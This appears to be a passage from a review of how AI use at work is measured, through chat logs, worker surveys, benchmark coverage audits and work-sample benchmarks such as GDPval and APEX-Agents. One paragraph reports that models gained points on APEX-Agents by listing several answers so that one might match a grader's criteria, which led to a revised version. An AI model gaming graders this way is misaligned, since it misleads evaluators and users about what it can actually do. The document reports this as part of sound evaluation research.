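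Logs also don't show the tasks that people gave up on, such as the bank reconciliations in the earlier example. *Learning curves* found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap was about four points after controls for task, model, country and other factors. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better, but people who kept failing may also have left, and Anthropic can't observe them.

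Each company also sees only its own traffic. If programmers move from Claude to a competitor, coding's share of Claude's log falls even though they write as much code with AI as before. Agents widen these gaps because much of the work no longer happens in chat. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25%, which a log of chats alone would not have shown.

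Finally, a completed conversation doesn't show whether anyone used the answer. A Stanford University group in Anthropic's pilot found that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim, and that over half of conversations involved delegating work that affects others or is hard to undo. This matters for risk because a wrong answer to a legal question can do more damage than a clumsy paragraph. But Claude made these classifications too, and it saw only the conversation, so it couldn't tell whether a user later signed a contract or checked it with a lawyer.

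Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that sell the products. They have published some unflattering results, such as Anthropic's lower productivity estimate and Google's finding that use within jobs is shallow. Still, they choose which products to include, which questions to ask and where to set the cut-offs. In Anthropic's pilot, the outside researchers chose their own questions and were free to publish unwelcome findings, but Anthropic ran the data collection and its research team had the final say on which data to share. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they couldn't check Claude's labels against them.

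## Surveys of workers about their use of AI

Unlike a usage log, a representative survey of workers covers every vendor and includes people who never use AI. Respondents also report their occupations, so there is no need to infer them with a classifier.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of workers to measure AI adoption task by task. The survey separately measures how common a task is among workers and how many of those workers use AI for it, whereas usage logs combine the two.

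### How the survey works

The Real-Time Population Survey is an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. The survey company Qualtrics invites people from a panel of about 15 million, aiming to match the population on age, sex, education, income and other traits. The researchers then weight the answers to match official statistics, including the mix of occupations. The panel's members signed up online and get paid for their answers, so they are not a random sample. However, the results for earnings and industry, which the sampling didn't target, are close to official figures.

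The task questions ran in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 5,000 people in each and nearly 14,000 workers in all. They had three steps:

1. Respondents typed in their job title and chose the closest match from a list of suggestions.
2. The survey showed them the ten detailed work activities that O*NET rates as most important for that occupation, and asked which ones they personally do. The average worker chose 4.7.
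3. Those who use generative AI for their job marked the activities for which they use it regularly.

Bick and colleagues call these activities tasks and calculate two indexes:

occupation adoption = workers who use AI for the job ÷ all workers in the occupation

task adoption = workers who use AI for the task ÷ all workers who do the task

A bookkeeper who uses AI only to draft emails counts as an adopter in the first index, but counts as a user in the second only if writing emails is among the ten activities shown.

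### Widespread but shallow

By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The table gives examples from the top and bottom of each index, excluding groups with fewer than 20 observations.

| Occupation | Adoption | Task | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3% | Read documents for technical information | 61.3% |
| Information security analysts | 85.4% | Write research reports | 60.7% |
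| Chief executives | 79.7% | Analyse data to identify trends | 57.5% |
| Licensed practical nurses | 10.4% | Drive trucks or other vehicles | 0% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | Present menus to customers | 0% |
| Animal caretakers | 5.3% | Record service or repair activities | 0% |

Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of occupations have adoption above 20%, but only about 40% have adoption above 50%. Just over 40% of tasks have adoption above 20%, fewer than 3% have adoption above 50%, and none have adoption above 70%.

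An occupation can have a higher AI adoption rate than any of its tasks because workers use AI for different parts of the same job. If ten workers all do the same five tasks and each uses AI for two of them, the occupation's adoption rate is 100%, but the average rate across the tasks is 40%.

AI use also takes up a small share of working time. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports the same survey's estimate that it accounted for 6.3% of all work hours in May 2026. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, they spend roughly a seventh of their working time using AI. Workers who use AI for a task rarely hand the task over to it. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 workers about ten common tasks. AI did most or all of the work for 10% of those who design computer systems or software,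 and for less than 7% of those who do each of the other tasks.

When many workers don't yet use AI for their tasks, any single weight per task is unstable. Suppose 1,000 workers keep records and 400 analyse data, and 200 in each group use AI for that task. A test weighted by the number of AI users would count the two tasks equally. If half of the remaining workers in each group then started using AI for the task, there would be 600 users for record keeping and 300 for data analysis, so record keeping should count twice as much.

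A single weight also hides large differences between people who do the same work. In Bick and colleagues' data, the task explains only 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%, while adding the worker's identity raises it to 44%. Some people use AI for much of their work, while others with similar tasks don't use it at all. Weights based on AI use therefore depend partly on which tasks the people who use AI most happen to do.

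Experience may explain some of this. Among current users, those who were already using AI six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, controlling for occupation and other factors. Workers are also more likely to use AI for a task if their other tasks have high adoption, which suggests that skills carry over between tasks. This result is fragile, since the estimated effect falls from 0.55 to a very imprecise 0.13 when workers are compared within the same detailed occupation. If learning does matter, the weights will change as people gain experience, even if the models stay the same.

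### How well exposure scores predict adoption

The survey also provides a test of exposure ratings. Across occupations, the GPT-4 ratings from 2023 explain 5% of the variation in adoption if they include only tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up. This rises to 40% with half credit for tasks that need extra software, and to 50% with full credit. Across tasks, the figures are 7%, 34% and 44%. So the ratings that assumed more capable software predicted adoption better.

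Felten and colleagues' index does slightly better, explaining 53% of the variation across occupations. Webb's patent index explains 23%, and a machine-learning score from 2018 explains less than 1%. Rai found that the Felten index closely tracks cognitive work, so a simple measure of desk work might predict adoption nearly as well.

The exposure scores are much worse at predicting whether an individual worker uses AI. A worker's occupation explains about 18% of the variation, and the best exposure scores explain 8% to 9%.

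In one of the largest misses, the ratings predict that 61% of medical secretaries use AI, but only 17% do. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, fixed procedures and limited technical skills hold back clerical workers. The ratings predict about 20% use among both construction equipment operators and laundry workers, but 61% and 49% of them report using AI. Where use exceeds the prediction, Bick and colleagues point to the freedom workers often have over how they do their jobs. A simpler explanation is that manual workers who answer online surveys are more comfortable with technology than their colleagues are. Some of the largest gaps may also be noise, because small samples produce extreme results and a list of the largest gaps will tend to pick them out.

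### Why surveys and logs disagree

Bick and colleagues calculated each activity's share of all the AI-assisted tasks that workers reported, then compared it with the activity's share of chats in logs from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Across O*NET's 332 intermediate activities, the survey shares have a correlation of 0.11 with ChatGPT's, 0.34 with Claude's and 0.10 with Copilot's. The logs also correlate only weakly with each other, at between 0.08 and 0.38.

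The table shows the top activity from each source. The last column is the share of US workers whose occupation includes the activity in O*NET.

| Activity | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials or documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Design computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gather information from physical or digital sources | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
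| Direct organisational operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

Bick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between the survey and the chat logs to classification. An economics professor who asks AI to analyse data for a paper is, in O*NET's terms, researching a topic in their field. A classifier that doesn't know the user's job will probably label the chat as data analysis, which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors. Classifiers therefore assign chats from many occupations to generic activities like editing. Consistent with this, a single activity accounts for between 50% and 64% of the total squared difference between the survey and each log. Merging the 332 activities into 37 broader ones raises the survey's correlation with ChatGPT from 0.11 to 0.54, but its correlation with Copilot only reaches 0.21.

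The logs could also be more concentrated because some people use AI far more often than others. The logs count every chat, while the survey counts each person once for each task they use AI for. Suppose ten programmers each ask AI for debugging help 50 times a day, and 100 managers each ask it for planning help once a week. Debugging makes up 96% of the chats in a five-day week but only 9% of the AI-assisted tasks in the survey, even if every label is right. Bick and colleagues include this factor in their model but can't measure how much of the gap it explains.

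The survey has its own bias against generic activities. An accountant who uses AI to edit reports can't say so unless editing is among the ten activities on the screen. The 0.1% estimate for editing's share of AI use at work is surely far too low. Bick and colleagues accept that many more people edit than O*NET implies, and suggest sorting chats by basic activities instead. This would also help benchmark designers, who can test whether a model edits a report well but can learn little from the category "direct organisational operations" about what a manager asked for.

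Timing may also contribute, because the comparison uses Claude data released in March 2025, before the first survey wave with task questions. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) lists releases through February 2026, so a fairer comparison is possible.

### A survey of Claude users

Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, launched in April 2026, has a very different sample. Anthropic invited users at random, then kept only respondents with at least five sessions between mid-May and early June. About 30% of these respondents work in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% are women. Anthropic says the sample doesn't represent the general population.

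The survey also differs in its main question about tasks, which asked respondents to estimate what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own, whether or not they use it that way. Their estimates were systematically higher than the share of tasks Anthropic observes in its logs. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year. Frequent users know more than most people about what AI can do, but they may use it often because their work suits it. Their answers can't be used to estimate how common AI use is among cashiers or nurses.

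The survey's advantage is that it links people's stated jobs to their sessions, with up to 20 sessions sampled per person. Giving a classifier the user's occupation could fix many of the errors Bick and colleagues describe, although the sample would still include only Claude users.

### How far to trust the answers

Small changes in a survey question can change the results substantially. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. Its definition of AI included voice recognition, and 30% of these users hadn't used AI in the past week. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that half of the employees in a Gallup survey used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 13% used it daily. Bick and colleagues ask about "regular" use, which respondents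 may interpret differently. The researchers treat their estimates as a lower bound because they expect people to overlook AI built into other software.

Self-reports can be fairly accurate when the use is recent and specific. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), permission to use AI raised students' use by 66 percentage points as measured by account activity, and by 61 points as measured by self-reports. But remembering one study session is easier than summarising months of work.

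People may also hide their AI use. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. The broadcaster KQED reports that the students put their peers' use 30 points higher than their own, and notes that they could be underreporting their own use, overestimating their peers' use, or both. If workers in some occupations are more embarrassed about using AI than others, underreporting will distort the weights as well as the totals.

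Rankings are probably more reliable than levels. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared workers' reports in Europe with the share of firms using AI and found a correlation of 0.86 across 303 industry-country combinations. In Bick and colleagues' survey, task adoption rates correlate at about 0.75 between waves. This suggests that random error is limited, but the correlation would not reveal a bias that stays the same from wave to wave.

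Small samples are a serious problem for detailed weights. The current version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) could use only 141 occupations with at least 20 respondents, even after pooling all four waves. With 20 respondents and adoption near 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. An estimate of zero is also uncertain. If 14% of the workers who do a task used AI for it, a random sample of 20 would still contain no users about 5% of the time.

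Adoption rates can fluctuate widely between quarters even for broad occupational groups. In FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a set of data series from the same survey, adoption in personal care and service jobs is 22%, 37% and 21% in three successive quarters. Over the same period, adoption among managers, a much larger group, rises steadily from 62% to 72%.

### Which weights to use

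Surveys give better weights for predicting disruption because they show how common a task is across the whole workforce. To estimate how much work AI could take over, a designer should weight each task by how much work it involves, preferably in hours, and report AI adoption separately. Multiplying the two would give less weight to tasks like record keeping, which many people don't yet use AI for and which better systems could change the most.

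Logs give better weights than surveys for checking how well a product serves its current users, because they count repeated requests and record what people asked for in far more detail. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot fails should weight by its own traffic, even if its users are unrepresentative.

A general benchmark of work could use survey and employment data to set the weight of each broad activity, and a usage log to supply realistic requests within it. If data analysis made up 8% of work but 30% of the log, it would get 8% of the score. Activities that hardly appear in any log, such as recording repairs, would need test items taken directly from the work.

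## Audits of which kinds of work existing benchmarks test

A weighted score needs test results for every kind of work it counts, so several teams have sorted the contents of existing benchmarks by kind of work. They found a lot of programming and very little management, record-keeping or work with other people.

### Programming and the labour market

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, audited 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in total. They sampled tasks from each benchmark in batches of five until further batches added no new kinds of work, which gave them 10,288 tasks. They then used GPT-5 to match each sampled task to the O*NET occupations it belongs to and the general activities it requires, such as getting information.

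Human annotators agreed with about nine in ten of these labels. The paper's main text gives 90.9% for occupations and 89.3% for activities, and its appendix gives 92% and 93% for what seems to be a larger check. The annotators graded GPT-5's labels instead of choosing their own, which tends to raise agreement. Some tasks also have no single right label. For example, "Build a music recommendation system" could belong to media or computing.

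The table compares three job families. The benchmark shares for computing and office work come from counts in *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a DeepLearning.AI article that also reports the study's employment and pay figures.

| Job family | Share of benchmark examples | US workers | Total annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 45% | 5.2 million | $564 billion |
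| Office and administrative support | 17% | 18.2 million | $870 billion |
| Management | 1.4% | 11 million | $1,326 billion |

Weighting by pay would give management more than twice the weight of computing, but in the benchmarks computing has about 32 times the weight of management. Wang and colleagues class 88% of management tasks as digital, so a lack of computer work doesn't explain its low weight. Legal work is 70% digital but makes up 0.3% of the benchmark examples.

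Wang and colleagues put computing at 7.6% of US employment, a figure that The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* repeats. But 5.2 million computing workers would be 7.6% of a workforce of 68 million, less than half the actual US workforce. The 4% that Anthropic used for comparison in its survey is closer, so the mismatch between computing's share of benchmarks and its share of employment is probably larger than the study suggests.

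The study's result for activities is weaker. Benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which Wang and colleagues say account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. But the study divides employment among 41 activities, so the average share is 2.4%, and getting information is above average. Benchmarks have a clearer gap in interacting with others, a whole group of activities that they barely test.

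These shares also depend on how the audit sampled tasks. It took 300 tasks from WorkArena, a test of business software with 16,833 tasks, and 300 from SWE-bench, a test of software repairs with 2,294. The audit shows which benchmarks researchers have built, but it doesn't weight them by how widely they are used.

### Ninety per cent of working hours

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses a language model to match prompts from 29 benchmarks to O*NET tasks, and counts a task as covered if at least five prompts match it. By this standard, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, spread over 208 of 923 occupations. Occupations with at least one covered task have between four and five on average, while the average occupation has about 20 tasks in total.

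Mercor combined these results with Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' estimates of time shares and concluded that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. If an AI system succeeded at 80% of the work in the covered tenth, its frequency-weighted success rate on all work could be anywhere from 8% to 98%, and reweighting the existing results couldn't narrow that range.

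The 90% depends heavily on how Mercor chose the benchmarks:

| Selection rule | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| At least 25 public tasks, though Mercor's own APEX tests also qualify | Tests that companies keep private |
| An agent has to carry out the task | Tests that ask questions or request advice |
| Tasks resemble common business work | Academic exams |
| A limited number of benchmarks per job family | Many tests of software and research |
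| Leading models haven't saturated the benchmark | Work that AI already does well |

Each rule can lower measured coverage. The last one most affects how to interpret the results, because it can make an occupation look untested when models have already passed its tests. Mercor acknowledges that an incomplete list understates coverage and calls the results provisional. The 90% also includes physical work such as driving and lifting, which a test of office agents couldn't cover, so the neglected share of computer work is probably smaller.

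Mercor has a commercial interest in these gaps because it sells training data and evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Wang and colleagues, who are academics, also found large gaps, which makes the general conclusion more credible. But Mercor used their method of labelling tasks with a language model, so the two audits could share some errors.

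The audits' results for management are compatible, even though they appear to conflict. Mercor finds coverage in 21 of 56 management occupations, a higher rate than for healthcare practitioners (12 of 89) or education (9 of 62). But five prompts are enough for an occupation to count as covered, so a job family can have fairly broad coverage and still make up only 1.4% of all examples.

Mercor also found that benchmarks are more likely to cover a task if its occupation has a large total wage bill, even after accounting for AI exposure. Benchmarks test many of the AI-exposed tasks that lawyers do, but hardly any that legal secretaries and court clerks do. Mercor infers that AI developers are starting with the largest labour markets, but its own preference for economically valuable tasks could have produced part of that pattern.

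### Reviewing work and structuring data

Miller and Tang grouped tasks from the survey of Danish workers into six uses of AI, then checked the groups against the 100 most common tasks in Claude's logs. Technical assistance was relevant to 65.1% of the usage those tasks accounted for, reviewing work to 58.9%, generating text or ideas to 25.5%, summarising to 16.6%, finding information to 16.6%, and structuring data to 4.0%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several uses.

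In 2025, Miller and Tang found no widely adopted benchmark that explicitly tested reviewing work or structuring data. The gap for reviewing work was probably smaller than 58.9% suggests, because they count correcting software errors as both technical assistance and reviewing work, and SWE-bench already tested software repairs.

The gap has partly closed since then. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, cite new benchmarks for reviewing proposed code changes. For other kinds of checking, which they call inspection, researchers mostly rely on substitutes such as classification or legal-reasoning questions. A good test of reviewing would also need some documents without errors, because otherwise a system could do well by flagging everything.

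Benchmarks also test record-keeping through substitutes, such as extracting information from documents and filling in forms. These cover parts of the work, but a clerk also has to notice that a customer already has a file, update the right one and leave it usable for the next person. *Self-building benchmarks*, a Brookings working paper, uses AI to write exams for work tasks, aiming to widen coverage cheaply. The leading models had median scores of 65% to 79% and were particularly weak at manipulating data. The scores are old, since the models date from 2025 or earlier, and a text-only exam can't test whether a system keeps a database in order.

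### Reweighting old tests for a bank

If benchmarks contain too much programming, one remedy is to keep the existing results and change the weights. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, tried this at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, using public scores for 288 models on 452 benchmarks. The method has four steps:

1. Assign each benchmark to one or more of O*NET's 41 general work activities.
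2. Weight each benchmark by how widely the top models' scores differ, how many recent models have a score on it, and how new those models are.
3. Compare every pair of models on each benchmark and combine the wins and losses into a rating for each activity, as in chess.
4. Average the activity ratings into scores for 38 areas of banking, such as payments or customer management.

The second step weights each benchmark by the product of three scores between 0 and 1: how well it separates models, how many results it has, and how recent the tested models are. A benchmark that separates models well (0.9) but has few results (0.2), mostly from older models (0.3), gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. Saturated tests separate models poorly, so they get little weight and don't have to be removed by hand.

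A bank can quickly choose which models to test further without running hundreds of models on confidential data. Pairwise comparison also avoids averaging scores from tests with very different scales. The exact benchmark weights matter little, since rankings from different weighting formulas had average correlations above 0.90 across four areas of banking.

Seventeen of the 41 activities, including staffing, coaching and resolving conflicts, have no public benchmark, so the scores can't measure them. The customer servicing score, for example, is supposed to include resolving conflicts, but it contains no evidence about how a model handles a dispute.

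The labels can also make a test sound more relevant than it is. MMLU, the academic multiple-choice test, counts as evidence of "judging the qualities of objects, services, or people". The trade banking scores depend entirely on one activity, analysing data or information. The 87 benchmarks for that activity include some finance tests, but also AIME, FrontierMath and several olympiad tests, so the trade banking scores partly reflect performance on contest mathematics.

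The scores are also not weighted by frequency. Each activity within an area of banking counts equally by default, however much time staff spend on it. The formula gives little weight to specialised compliance tests because few companies report results on them. Hudson warns that a good average can hide a serious failure in one activity.

The ratings discard the size of each win, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 20. They also measure models only against each other. A model rated 70 is two standard deviations above the average but could still fail too often for a bank to use. Hudson's method is therefore useful for shortlisting models, but it can't show whether any of them does common work well enough.

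### The case for testing so much software

Wang and colleagues attribute the skew to "methodological convenience". Programming tasks are easy to state, and a computer can run the finished code to check whether it works. This advantage matters because an unreliable grade for a management task might be worth less than a reliable one for code. It justifies building programming benchmarks first, but not treating their average score as a measure of work in general.

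A stronger defence is that coding skill carries over to other tasks. An agent that can write programs can also clean up a spreadsheet or move records between systems. Wang and colleagues accept that better programming could speed up other work, and *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* calls software engineering an "incubator" for agents in other fields.

Results from accounting fit this view. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a Mercor study in which 12 junior accountants averaged about 37% on a set of accounting tasks. Eighteen months earlier the best models had scored lower, and now several score at or near 100%. But Foody says Mercor has spent two years helping AI companies train and evaluate models on real work, so the improvement could have come from training on accounting.

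Other evidence suggests that coding skill carries over to other work only to a limited extent. Noqta's company blog post *Agents Last Exam* describes a benchmark of professional tasks. An agent using GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but about 26% on the new benchmark's command-line tasks. The new tasks may be harder, so the drop alone doesn't prove that coding skill fails to transfer. The causes of failure are more informative. Missing knowledge of the field caused 31% of the failures, poor strategy or giving up early caused 47%, and bugs and formatting errors caused only 22%, which suggests that writing better code would directly fix only about a fifth of the failures.

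Carry-over is also least likely to help with work that depends on other people. Wang and colleagues found that agents did best on self-contained activities and struggled to coordinate with others, even on fairly simple tasks.

### Covered tasks and real work

An audit that matches a prompt to "prepare financial reports" shows that the two are about the same subject, but not that the prompt includes what makes the work difficult. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 27% of the tasks required only one kind of activity. Tasks generated automatically tended to be simpler than those written by people.

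Hua and colleagues suggest checking which activity a benchmark tests, in what setting, and what finished product it scores. They apply this to individual tasks from three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Create a tool for assessing the risk of grant applicants | Whether the tool works in an actual grant review |
| OfficeQA Pro | Calculate inflation-adjusted defence spending from Treasury records | Whether a colleague could check the working |
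| APEX-SWE | Write a script that uploads a file to cloud storage | Access controls, monitoring and undoing a faulty release |

All three tasks resemble real work, and simplifying them makes the results easier to grade and reproduce. But the instructions already specify what to produce, whereas someone who manages grants may first have to work out that the office needs a risk assessment, and then persuade colleagues to use it.

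Attempts to fill the gap in management have the same problem. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses business-case questions to estimate performance in occupations that include general managers and chief executives, and many of the leading models average above 0.85. This kind of test extends benchmark coverage to management, but answering questions about a case is a small part of running a company.

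Barton's accounting result has a similar limit. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts at four tasks and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. But the tasks were simplified versions of ones from Mercor's accounting benchmark, with clear instructions, so the result doesn't show how the model would do when a client's records are incomplete and nobody has said what the problem is.

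Scores on realistic tasks can be misleading once the tasks are public. Mercor compared models on the original GDPval tasks and on its own extended set. Claude Opus 5 fell from 85.6% to 62.9%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 85.2% to 57.8%. Claude Fable 5 fell less, from 78.6% to 65.3%, and moved from last of the three to first. Harder tasks could explain why all three scores fell, but the change in order suggests that some models had become better at the public tasks than at the kind of work those tasks represent.

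## Benchmarks made from samples of paid work

GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known work-sample benchmark. It also uses more economic data than the others to choose its tasks.

### How OpenAI built GDPval

The OpenAI team chose the contents from the top down:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.
2. In each sector they looked for the five occupations with the largest total wages among those that are mostly digital. This gave them 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year.
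3. They recruited professionals from each occupation to write at least 30 tasks, or 1,320 in all.

GPT-4o labelled each O*NET task as digital or not, and the team weighted the tasks by the average of their O*NET ratings for frequency, importance and relevance. An occupation counts as digital if digital tasks make up at least 60% of its total task weight. The ratings therefore helped decide which occupations were included, but they don't affect the score.

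The task writers had at least four years of experience and an average of 14. Each wrote a request based on their own work, usually with reference files, and supplied a finished product, the deliverable. In one example from the review *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to send a customer a quote, using a price spreadsheet and international standards found on the web.

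Each task went through about five human reviews, and an automated screen flagged tasks that looked too simple, such as five minutes of work. The median task in the public set takes a professional five hours. That length suits a test of substantial projects, but much of an office day consists of short tasks like the ones the screen was built to flag.

### What a win means

OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation. Professionals from the same occupation grade a model by comparing its deliverable with the human one, without being told which is which. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the model's work, and the usual headline figure adds ties. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when the benchmark launched, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

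These judgements depend partly on taste. Two experts who compared the same pair of deliverables agreed 71% of the time. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on following instructions and calculating correctly.

A win rate also differs from a success rate, because a model can lose a comparison with work that is still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losses. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of the ratings, the expert preferred the model's work. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including 3% that were catastrophic, meaning the work was harmful or dangerously wrong.

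Suppose a model wins or ties 40% of comparisons and its losses divide in the same way. Then it loses 60% of comparisons, but only about 17% of its deliverables are unfit for use and about 2% are dangerous. The win rate can also overstate how many deliverables are usable, since a model can beat a poor human deliverable.

### Where the economic weights stop

Total wages determine which occupations GDPval includes, but each occupation then gets the same weight, 1/44 or about 2.3%, regardless of its wage bill. Tasks within an occupation also count equally, although the public tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours of work and from about $13 to $4,114 in estimated value.

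Weighting tasks by hours would have lowered the headline scores, because win rates were highest on tasks that take less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

Anyone with the results for individual tasks could reweight them by hours or wages, but reweighting can't make up for tasks that were never included. By OpenAI's count, the public tasks involve only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks in its comparison, or 14%.

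### Three other samples

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses finished projects from the market rather than tasks written by experts. Most of its 240 projects came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who received $41 on average for each sample of old work they supplied. The projects include architectural plans, animations and computer games. Three evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

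For *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), Mercor had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers act out a client project for five to ten days. Professionals then wrote tasks around the files and messages the teams had produced, about 166 files per project. An agent might have to find the right version of a financial model and calculate one ratio from it. Another AI model checks the answer against a list of criteria, about four on average, and the agent passes only if the answer meets all of them.

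*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) also uses projects that experts have already completed, often over days or weeks. Engineers turned the projects into tasks with checkable results, such as a circuit-board layout. Scripts grade most of the work against a hidden reference, and a pass requires full credit.

| Test | Source of tasks | Human time per task | Grading | Best score at launch | Latest best score |
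|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals write them | 7 hours on average | Experts compare deliverables | 47.6% (October 2025) | 86.0% (2026, Mercor's leaderboard) |
| Remote Labor Index | Finished freelance projects | 29 hours on average | Human evaluators vote | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Professionals write them after a simulated project | Under 2 hours on average | AI model checks criteria | 24.0% (January 2026) | 82.4% (autumn 2026) |
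| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' finished projects | Hours to weeks | Mostly scripts | 24.0% (June 2026) | 45.9% (November 2026) |

AI systems have clearly improved on this kind of work, but the launch and latest scores don't come from identical tests. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 86.0% on GDPval's public tasks and 61.8% on Mercor's extended set.

Mercor revised APEX-Agents in September 2026 after finding that models were gaining points by listing several answers, one of which might match. Version 1.1 gives no credit for this, according to *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026). The new version also has half as many tasks, and their clearer specifications raised scores overall. The revision therefore accounts for some of the rise from 24.0% to 82.4%, the score that Mercor's *APEX newsletter* reports for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

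As the models tested on the Remote Labor Index improved, the agents were also given more time and better tools. The first agents had one hour per project and little specialist software. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts. With this setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects, although The Decoder and the newsletter Import AI (2026) give 16.1%.

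### Why one model gets such different scores

In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4% on APEX-Agents but 40.2% on Agents' Last Exam. It ranked first on WorkplaceAgents with only 21.2%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. All three benchmarks use professional tasks, so a reader could take any of these scores as the share of office work that AI can do.

Some of the gap comes from what the model has to produce. In the original APEX-Agents, 422 of 480 tasks required only a written message. Most Remote Labor Index projects require visual or audio work. In one, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom. It delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it should have been rendered from was crude and misshapen.

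Scores also depend on the passing standard. On the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 earned 63.4% of the available credit but fully passed only 34.3% of tasks. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* reports a similar gap on its business-case questions, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% with partial credit and 49.6% when an answer had to meet every criterion. It is reasonable to give partial credit if a colleague will finish the work, and to require every criterion if the result goes straight to a client.

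The way designers choose tasks can also lower scores. The people writing APEX-Agents tasks could try them on leading models and make them harder. A low launch score therefore partly reflects a search for tasks that those models failed, and is weak evidence of how often they would fail in a bank's ordinary work.

A test can also detect whether agents look for missing requirements, but only if its prompts leave some out. APEX-Agents 1.1 puts some of a task's requirements in emails and documents, and tells the agent that they may be there. Even so, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched the project's communications in only about 15% of runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 93.1%. Kimi K3's pass rate on a task was 29.7 percentage points higher when it did search.

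GDPval win rates fell as tasks got longer, but success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects took professionals more time. The Center for AI Safety notes, for example, that current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Weighting by hours would therefore have lowered scores on GDPval but probably not on the Remote Labor Index.

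The same model can get different scores on the same tasks in different set-ups. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) ran APEX-Agents with each model's default reasoning effort and its own selection of tools, and states that its scores aren't comparable with the public leaderboard, which uses maximum effort.

### Setting adoption beside success

The Open Source Economic Index, published in June 2026, uses a public usage log to measure what people use AI for, then tests an agent on tasks from some of the same occupations. The other tests do not combine these two kinds of evidence.

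*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* starts with about 1.67 million distinct English chats from WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations. A language model classed 47% of them as work-related and summarised each request. A search program then found the three O*NET tasks closest in meaning to each summary, and another model removed poor matches. This left about 668,000 chats with at least one matching task.

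AI use was common in finance, computing and the arts, but only 0.4% of occupations showed it for at least three-quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4% in Anthropic's first report. WildChat has fewer conversations, so the index used a lower threshold for counting a task, which makes the two figures only roughly comparable.

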